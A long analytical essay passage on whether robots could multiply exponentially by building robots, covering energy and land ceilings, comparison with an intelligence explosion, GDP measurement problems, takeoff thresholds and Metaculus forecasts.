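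The answer is reasonable for making machine parts, but his estimate leaves out the power supply and the mines. A shop that works five times as fast for its weight needs about five times as much power per kilogram, and shrinking the machines doesn't increase the intensity of sunlight. Doubling every five weeks requires an energy payback time of 50 days or less. Today's solar panels take longer than that to generate the energy used to make them, while Binder's thin film would be fast enough. Without better panels, the miniature shops would have to draw power from a grid that grew more slowly than they did.

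### How many doublings are possible

Energy also limits how many robots the Earth can support. Forethought starts from the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the planet. If 5 per cent of it ran robots that used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, it could support 100 trillion robots. That is a billionfold increase from 100,000 humanoids, or about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling a year and 180 years at the recent pace of one every six years.

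That ceiling is too high for the machines Binder describes. Five per cent of the sunlight is 10^16 watts. At 40 watts per square metre, his panels would have to cover 250 million square kilometres, but the Earth has only about 150 million square kilometres of land. The robots would also need space, and 100 trillion of them would have 1.5 square metres of land each.

Robots would probably also use more energy than a human body. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes about 1 kilowatt per robot, and its figures for data centres add about 0.4 kilowatts for the AI that controls it. If solar panels covered a tenth of all land, and a tenth of their output ran the robots and their AI while factories, mines and people used the rest, there would be enough power for about 43 billion robots, or roughly five for every living person. The stock would reach that number after 19 doublings instead of 30, because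 a ceiling more than 2,000 times lower removes only 11 doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar extend the experience curves over the whole billionfold increase, starting from a doubling time of one year. If halving the doubling time took five doublings of the stock, the doubling time would fall to about six days. With three doublings it would fall to nine hours, and with one to 0.03 seconds. They use this range to argue that robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks before running out of room, but they don't predict sub-second doubling.

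The fastest case is impossible because a robot could not even pick up a part in 0.03 seconds. In that time, a dropped bolt falls about half a centimetre, and light travels less than the diameter of the Earth.

The nine-hour case also fails because it conflicts with the energy budget behind the ceiling. Making a kilogram of steel takes about 13 MJ, and a kilogram of aluminium about 76 MJ. At 30 MJ per kilogram, the materials for a 100 kg robot would take 3,000 MJ. Doubling the number of robots in nine hours would therefore require more than 90 kilowatts per existing robot, but the ceiling of 100 trillion robots allows only 100 watts each.

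Even if all 10^16 watts went into making materials, and none into running the robots, growing from 50 trillion to 100 trillion robots would take almost six months. The number of robots can double very quickly only while it is small relative to the power supply. Near the ceiling, each doubling would take longer than the one before, no matter how much the robots' makers had learned.

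## How the claim differs from an intelligence explosion

Growth in the number of robots is physically limited because each new robot needs metal, energy and a factory to build it. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, could begin without any of these. In its simplest form, AI would write more efficient programs for existing computers. An intelligence explosion does need a steady supply of new ideas, while robots could multiply by copying a fixed design.

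| | Intelligence explosion | Growth in robot numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The cognitive capability of AI systems | The number of robots |
| What feeds back | Better AI does better research on AI | Robots build more robots, with the factories and power stations they need |
| Length of one cycle | About three months to train a new leading model | One to two years to build a typical factory, about six months at best |
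| New ideas | Necessary in every cycle | Unnecessary if technology stays the same |
| Where growth stops | When improvements run out | When energy, materials or space run out |

### More workers or cleverer workers

The two claims are closer in the usual mathematical models than in the table, because those models contain no measure of intelligence. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, several of them start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

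dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA and

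dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

This is the earlier growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. In the long run, each doubling of research labour yields λ/β doublings of efficiency, and growth is faster than exponential if that ratio is above 1. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so growth could be faster or slower than exponential. If λ is 0.6, a ratio of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes 7 per cent less time than the one before, while a ratio of 0.4 means that each takes nearly twice as long, and progress soon becomes very slow.

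The equation for robots has no β. Copying an existing machine uses up no ideas, so r stays at 1 however hard research becomes.

Ord calls the process in these models an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", because the number of AI workers grows but none of them has to become cleverer. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also do research that raised its intelligence. The robot-growth hypothesis also describes a growing population of identical workers, but its robots multiply through construction rather than research.

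### Three feedback loops

Davidson and his co-authors divide the intelligence explosion into three feedback loops. They measure growth in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Doubling the number of chips would double effective compute, and so would software that needs half as much computing for the same result.

| Loop | What happens in it | Main delay | Chance that it could sustain accelerating progress alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
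|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI improves algorithms, training data and other software | Months, to train new models | about 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | AI designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months, to refit plants and produce the new chips | about 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | AI and robots make more chips | Years, to build new chip plants | about 80% | a hundred thousandfold |

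If the software loop is strong enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion by itself. If not, software and chip technology together might, and Davidson and colleagues put the chance that those two would accelerate at about 75 per cent. With chip production added, in what they call a "full-stack" intelligence explosion, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. They call these probabilities very rough, and the estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

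The chip production loop overlaps with the growth of a robot economy. In the fully automated version of the loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the chip plants. The same mines, power stations and construction crews could serve robot factories, and a robot economy would have to make chips anyway.

The loop is highly likely because twice as many robots can build twice as much, whereas twice as many researchers may not make twice as many discoveries. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, lists among its topics why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

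But the 80 per cent is the chance of acceleration, which the robot-growth hypothesis doesn't claim. To argue for acceleration, Davidson and colleagues add that robots would probably improve robot technology at least a little, and that innovation would make up for scarcer raw materials, as it has in the past.

Without such improvements, a robot economy could grow quickly while AI progressed more slowly than it has in recent years. A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently brought a jump in capability about as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes about three years. If robots doubled the number of chips every year and nothing else improved, it would take ten years.

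The loops would also favour different countries. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and leading developers, and perhaps to concentrate power in a single company. A full-stack explosion would depend on mines, construction and energy, so China and the Gulf states could play a large part. Growth in robot numbers would depend on the same industries.

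### The four combinations

Either kind of growth could happen without the other. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two camps that expect them to happen together. The first, whose members tend to come from mathematics, philosophy and computer science, expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The second, made up mostly of economists, thinks better algorithms will contribute little and expects chips and robots to speed up growth gradually over 5 to 20 years. Each kind of growth would help the other, because AI could design better robots and robots could build data centres and power stations.

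Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes robots without superintelligence. Each would be roughly as capable as a human worker, but there would be an unusual number of them. Epoch AI's models, as 80,000 Hours reports them, imply that general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy about every 2.6 years.

Binder doesn't expect this combination to last. He argues that within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and the technology they developed would change production even more. He excludes superintelligence as a cautious assumption, to show that rapid growth doesn't depend on it.

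Superintelligence without robots would provide excellent advice, but factories would remain ordinary. Mathematics and philosophy could advance quickly, but much of science would be held up by the need for physical experiments. 80,000 Hours expects the intelligence explosion to fizzle out in this case, because once everyone had the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it cost to make.

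This combination also looks unstable, because robotics would become the most profitable activity in the world. It could last only if useful robots remained too hard for even superintelligent engineers to build, or if governments banned them. 80,000 Hours presents it as the point at which growth in intelligence alone would run out, and doesn't predict that the world will stay there.

The remaining possibility is that neither happens. AI might become extremely good at mathematics and programming but remain unable to do so many other tasks that the economy carries on as before. 80,000 Hours points out that electric lighting was revolutionary but didn't create a self-sustaining loop, because people who have enough lamps stop buying more.

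Most economists' growth forecasts fit this case. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology rather than economics. This is a good reply to forecasts for the whole century, but someone forecasting slow growth for the next ten years may be assuming only that full automation will take longer than that.

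AI researchers have been undecided about the intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent, about the same as in earlier surveys since 2016. The question covered AI research and all other technology together, so there is no separate estimate for robots.

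### Which would come first

Forethought expects the intelligence explosion to start first and run faster. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical production, and all of it can take place on computers. It also produces many documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, while data on physical work are expensive to collect. Davidson and colleagues add that AI companies can study their own employees' work directly.

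Evidence from 2026 supports the first part of this claim. Binder wrote in August that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The same month, Ord mentioned AI that runs experiments and finds better training algorithms, but called these minor examples of partial automation.

The clearest reason to expect an intelligence explosion to run faster than growth in the number of robots is that a company can run millions of copies of a capable AI in parallel once it has trained one. Manufacturing as many humanoid robots would take years, even if the design were perfect. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories could make 100 million to one billion human-sized robots a year if converted, but Denain and Rivière's estimates for humanoids were far lower because precision gears are scarce.

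Forethought also compares rates of improvement. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The doubling time for robot technology is perhaps one to four years. This comparison matters for an industrial explosion only if the robots improve as they multiply.

For those robots, the relevant comparison is with growth in the number of AI workers that a fixed stock of chips can run. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that the same chips can run has more than tripled each year, which means doubling in under eight months. A robot population that doubled every year would grow only somewhat more slowly. The gap would widen if AI research sped up. 80,000 Hours reports that Davidson's most likely estimate is three years of AI progress in one year, which would multiply the number of AI workers by 27 in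 that year and give a doubling time of about two and a half months.

In theory, robots might match even that pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a doubling time of months as possible even if robots finance all their own growth. But like Forethought's five-month figure, this estimate leaves out the time needed to build factories.

If returns to research are weak, the order could reverse, with significantly superhuman AI arriving only after a long industrial expansion. In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough to make AI progress accelerate. Because chip plants take years to build, a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up later. They consider this scenario fairly plausible because they put even odds on the software loop.

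The gap in timing could also be short. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He doesn't think robot hardware is the obstacle, since people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work since the 1940s. This argument is persuasive for an AI with the full range of human skills, but an AI good only at programming and AI research could start an intelligence explosion well before it could do every remote job.

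Governments could also influence the order. Ord suggests that the dangers of self-improving AI might justify limits on how much capabilities can rise in a month, compulsory pauses, or bans on some methods. If such rules applied to AI research but not factories, robots run by existing AI could multiply while intelligence grew slowly.

### Which objections carry over

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively. He limits his argument to intelligence, and says in a footnote that some weaker economic claims are highly contentious but deserve serious consideration. Several of his reasons are weak objections to exponential growth in the number of robots, but others apply more strongly to robots than to intelligence.

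The difficulty of finding new ideas is mainly an objection to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

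Binder calls this objection "beside the point" for his estimate, which assumes no research at all. That is correct once the machines exist. Before then, people or AI must work out how to automate the last essential tasks, and later growth may require substitutes for oil and copper. Diminishing returns to research could therefore delay the start of robot growth or end it sooner, but they would not slow the copying in between.

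Thorstad also objects that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. Growth in the number of robots doesn't depend on turning computing power into intelligence. Twice as many robots can lay twice as many bricks, provided they have the materials.

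Physical limits constrain the growth of a robot population more than that of software. Thorstad notes that modern transistors are only about ten atoms wide and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. A software explosion could avoid both problems for some time by using existing chips better, but a robot population can't double without doubling the supply of steel and electricity. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that with current technology, energy production limits growth more than any other industry does.

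Bottlenecks affect both claims, but in different ways. Thorstad notes that if a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be shortened, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. In a factory, a slow step is often less of a problem because it can run in parallel. If a furnace takes a week to heat up, ten furnaces still supply ten times as much metal as one. The serious bottleneck for robots is a step that nobody can duplicate, such as a task that only people can do. In the models of Aghion and colleagues, such steps can prevent an explosion whether machines produce the goods or the ideas.

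Thorstad's remaining objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that showing very fast growth is physically possible is not enough. This objection also applies to the von Neumann growth rate. The robot claim still needs less evidence, because it requires neither an accelerating growth rate nor machines far beyond human ability.

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers also applies in part to robot growth. Chalmers argues that a more intelligent designer will always be able to design proportionately more intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that this single example, from one moment early in the history of computing, provides little evidence about what would happen after many rounds of improvement.

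The corresponding assumption for robots is that twice as many machines, with twice the inputs, produce twice as much. This assumption has much better support, because economists widely accept it and have tested it in ordinary industries. But Binder's main estimate describes only the economy of 2017, so it can't show that the proportions would hold in an economy a thousand times larger.

### Whether more of the same is enough

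More computing power doesn't necessarily mean more intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of AI programs in a simulated world whose computing power keeps growing. If the extra power speeds up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has become slower. If it adds more inhabitants instead, each still has a limited mind. The larger society might produce inventions faster, and might count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant. But Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

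Faster thinking helps more when the world doesn't speed up too, because the programs have more time to consider each decision. Even then, Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Walsh's blunter version of the point, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power is implausible, even if algorithms improve. This conflicts with the idea of a software explosion, in which Davidson and colleagues think efficiency could improve a trillionfold. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. 80,000 Hours would accept as superintelligent a group of AIs that were no cleverer than the best people but thought 60 times as fast and could copy themselves. Hutter would call that a gain in speed. Either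 way, a company with such a workforce would have an enormous advantage over its rivals.

A billion robots of one design can do only the tasks that a single one could attempt, apart from work that needs many robots at once. Hutter's contrast between inward and outward explosions helps show why their number could still matter. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into ever better computers, until they reach the best design that physics allows. In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of the same efficiency, until no usable matter is left.

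Growth in robot numbers at fixed technology is an outward explosion. Hutter considers this kind the greater threat to outsiders because it competes with them for resources, but he has in mind superintelligent competitors that people could not resist. If the robots had human ability, the danger would depend more on who controlled them and how much land and energy their owners could claim.

History gives some support to the idea that greater quantity can be enough for a singularity. IEEE Spectrum's essay says the Industrial Revolution deserves the name "singularity" because world output began to double about 60 times as fast, without a comparable rise in human intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because the Industrial Revolution also brought a stream of new inventions, which robots of a fixed design would not.

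The number of robots is a poor guide to when such a break would occur. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates growth through ordinary manufacturing from growth in which androids (humanoid robots) build other androids. Conventional factories could in principle make as many androids as there are people, and androids could take over the whole production chain while they were still a small minority. In the paper's model, even if strong feedback from androids building androids began in 2035, androids could outnumber people by 2050 only with a very large growth coefficient.

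A few million robots that could produce all their own successors would be a bigger change than ten billion robots that depended on human factory workers.

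## How one could tell that such growth had begun

A count of robots doesn't show who built them. To tell whether the robot-growth hypothesis was coming true, a forecaster would also need to know about the human work that went into building the robots and about the rest of the economy.

### Four tests

The doubling time of the robot stock is the easiest sign to check. A forecaster could ask whether the number of industrial robots in use will double three times in a row, each time within two years. The IFR's yearly count, which now doubles in about eight years, would give the answer. The test doesn't measure what causes the growth, so any popular product could pass it. A real robot economy might also fail it, since statistics on industrial robots may leave out the self-driving excavators and cranes that Binder expects in the workforce of an automated economy.

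Another test is how much human work goes into each robot, which has to be counted across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot takes 500 hours of human work, of which final assembly takes only 20. A company that fully automated assembly could advertise that robots built its robots, although 96 per cent of the human work would remain. Input-output tables could help to trace the other 480 hours, but they appear slowly. The Census Bureau runs the underlying survey every five years, and the latest detailed American tables describe 2017. An economy that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in nine years, so tables that old would be almost useless for measuring it.

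The third test, which is the closest to the hypothesis, is whether robot production keeps doubling while the total hours that people work in the supply chain stay the same. Ordinary gains in labour productivity, at about 2 per cent a year, would take 35 years to double output. But Forethought's tenfold gain from AI that directs human workers would produce more than three doublings even if robots did not reproduce, so a cautious forecaster would wait for at least five doublings.

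This test could also give a false negative. Binder thinks more people might go to work in factories during the early boom, because robots would still be scarce and production would pay well. Human hours would then rise just as the robots were beginning to multiply. Comparing growth rates would partly solve the problem. If robot production doubled while human hours rose by a tenth, extra workers could explain only a small part of the growth.

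Electricity generation is the best of the simple physical measures. Governments already publish it, and a kilowatt-hour means the same thing every year. But Binder estimates that the first doubling would take about four years, so a forecaster who waited for it would learn of the change late. The output of machine tools and metals would rise sooner, but it also rises when a country prepares for war. Switching cars and heating from oil to electricity also raises generation without raising output, a problem that total energy use avoids.

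Prices and wages would be poor early signs. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid each other for machinery and construction workers. 80,000 Hours expects wages to boom in the initial stages, because tasks that AI can't yet do, including many manual jobs, would hold back everything else. The fall in labour's share of income that Trammell and Korinek predict would be good supporting evidence later on, and it would stand out because that share has long been roughly stable.

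### Why GDP could give the wrong answer

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. He avoids the conversion because it relies on prices, which an industrial explosion would disrupt. Once machines make everything, including more machines, goods become "exponentially cheap". He adds that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds, regardless of price.

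An economy with two products shows how large the problem can be. Factories make 100 units of goods a year, and people provide 100 units of services, such as childcare. Each unit costs $1, so nominal GDP is $200. For the next ten years, robots double the output of goods each year and the price per unit halves, while the quantity and price of services stay the same. At the end, the factories make 102,400 units of goods a year, which sell for about a tenth of a cent each. People still spend $100 on goods and $100 on services, so nominal GDP is still $200.

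Economists correct for price changes by calculating "real" GDP, but the answer depends on which prices they use.

| Prices used to value output | Growth in real GDP over ten years |
|---|---|
| Prices in the first year | 512-fold |
| Prices updated every year | 32-fold |
| Prices in the last year | 2-fold |

The middle row follows the method of the US statistical office, which measures each year's growth at both old and new prices, averages the two, and links the yearly results. This gives growth of 41 per cent a year, although the output of goods grows by 100 per cent a year. If goods made up only a tenth of spending throughout, the same method would give less than 8 per cent.

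GDP growth would be close to physical growth if owners reinvested most of their output, because GDP counts new machines as investment and goods would then make up most of spending. Physical output has the same problem, since adding steel to electricity requires a common unit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses dollars and warns readers not to take each industry's share of output "too literally", because relative prices would shift. The choice of unit stops mattering once every industry grows at the same rate, but industries grow at very different rates during the transition, so tracking tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours separately is safer then.

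### The thresholds of Davidson and Christiano

The two best-known thresholds both use world output. One is from Davidson (2021), whose *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* calls growth "explosive" if the world economy grows by 30 per cent a year, about ten times the average since 1900. At that rate, the economy would double every 2.6 years.

The research group AI Impacts describes a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is misleading, since doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 per cent a year. Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

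The robot-growth hypothesis sets no minimum speed, so it could be true even if growth met neither threshold. A robot economy that doubled every six years would grow by about 12 per cent a year. Its doubling time would have to fall below 2.6 years to reach Davidson's threshold, and below four years to reach the other threshold, a four-year doubling of world output.

The simple model of an automated sector with outside investment gives an idea of the timing. The table uses the same figures as before, with investors diverting 13 per cent of the old economy's output, and sets that output at 1 unit a year.

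| Year after full automation becomes possible | Total output at the end of the year | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 17% |
| 4 | 1.72 | 26% |
| 5 | 2.38 | 38% |
| 6 | 3.57 | 50% |
| 8 | 9.70 | 69% |

Growth passes Davidson's threshold in the fifth year, and the first four-year doubling ends a little over halfway through that year. Output never doubles within a single year, because growth levels off at 82 per cent. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, even though the economy grows almost tenfold in eight years. In the model, investors start at once and the whole world takes part, so the real dates would probably be later.

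*A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates that the boundary lies where AI output triples every year, assuming that AI can fully replace people and that total output is human output plus AI output. At that rate, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from almost nothing to match human output, which also doubles the total if human output grows a little. If AI output grows more slowly, the four-year doubling comes first.

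Tripling every year means doubling about every seven and a half months. At the one-year doubling time that Binder estimates for 2017 production methods, the takeoff would be slow in Christiano's sense. For methods suited to cheap robot labour, he estimates four to eight months, so the takeoff could be fast or slow. The time needed to build up heavy industry would make a four-year doubling more likely to come first.

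Even a slow takeoff could give little warning. In the critical case, if human output stays constant, the world economy grows by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 per cent in the four years before the year in which it doubles. Two thirds of the increase in output over those four years comes in the last one.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* criticises Christiano's test for relying on GDP. The two-product example supports this criticism, because goods output doubles every year from the start but measured GDP never doubles in a year. Christiano's test would therefore classify the takeoff as slow, however quickly the change came. Davidson's threshold has the same weakness. Even with goods output doubling every year, official growth would exceed 30 per cent only if goods made up more than about 37 per cent of spending.

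### Products that would have passed

Fast doubling is common in young industries, so it does not by itself show that robots are building robots. Forethought uses solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as evidence that factories can expand quickly, but people built all three.

| Product | What grew | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | Number of units, at times of high demand | 2 years |
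| AI chips | Yearly production | 1 year |
| Robotic lawn mowers | Recent sales or output | under 6 months |
| Humanoid robots | Shipments, early 2026 | 6 months |

The chip figure comes from 80,000 Hours. The lawn mower figure follows from growth of more than 300 per cent a year, which Denain and Rivière mention among recent surges in robot production. These lawn mowers are robots, but they don't make other lawn mowers.

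Humanoids easily pass the first test but show no sign of passing the others. Few do factory work yet, and even 50,000 humanoids drawing a kilowatt each would use only 50 megawatts, far too little to notice in the world's energy statistics.

The source of the money also suggests that people are driving the growth. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that funding for humanoid robotics rose from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about $240,000 for each of the roughly 18,000 humanoids that IDC counted that year, while the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000. Investors are paying for the growth in the hope of later profits, whereas in a self-sustaining robot economy the robots' own output would pay for most of the new robots. A forecaster could therefore also check what share of the industry's investment comes from its earnings, though this would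 be an imperfect sign because earnings could also come from software subscriptions or a fad for dancing robots.

Recoveries are another possible false positive. If a disaster cut world output by 40 per cent, growth of 30 per cent the next year would make up only part of the loss. The forecasting platform Metaculus excludes such cases by comparing output with the highest level in any earlier year.

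### Dated forecasts

In his full report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson put the probability of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10 per cent or more. He based this on a chance of more than 30 per cent that human-level AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth would follow. He also gave at least a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

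Later forecasts on Metaculus are more favourable to rapid growth. In November 2025, the estimate for *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (Metaculus, 2020) was January 2055. In October 2025, forecasters on *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (Metaculus, 2020) gave a 58 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Forecasters gave a 43 per cent chance of a yes to *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), which covers the years before 2050. The forecast for Christiano's test, in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (Metaculus, 2018), was 57 per cent in April 2025.

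The forecast for energy is closer to what Binder measures, and its date is much later. Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* gave 2082 in December 2024 and 2073 about a year later. If GDP understated physical growth, energy should pass the 30 per cent mark first. The forecasters expect the opposite order, perhaps because they think much of the growth will come from software and services. But only about 40 people had answered the energy question, compared with 114 for GDP, and the energy forecasts ranged from 2038 to 2175.

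Most forecasts about robots are forecasts of sales. Bank of America expects shipments of humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, doubling about every 13 months. Its starting figure looks high next to the 38,000 that Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026, though Chinese industry bodies claim more than that for the first half alone. In October 2025, the Metaculus (2024) estimate for humanoid sales in 2030 was 3.47 million. *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, a small market by RemNi on the play-money prediction platform Manifold, stood at 76 per cent in December 2025. Denain and Rivière get about 75 million humanoids by 2031 by extending recent trends, but they call that figure much more speculative than their projections for other robots.

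In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house without human help by August 2032, though only 21 people had answered the question. This would matter because construction is the largest industry in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but the robots might still depend on people for the bricks, wiring and windows.

The scenario AI 2027 describes something closer to a robot economy. 80,000 Hours cites it as an example of an accelerating industrial explosion, which goes further than the robot-growth hypothesis. The scenario's dates depend on its assumption that developers create an automated coder in 2027.

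None of these Metaculus and Manifold questions is about who makes the robots. One that was might read: "Before 2035, will world production of humanoid robots double within two years without any increase in the human hours spent making them, including their parts and materials?" Ordinary improvements in productivity could still produce one such doubling, so a second question should be about five in a row. Settling either question would require companies to disclose the hours worked by their suppliers' employees as well as their own.
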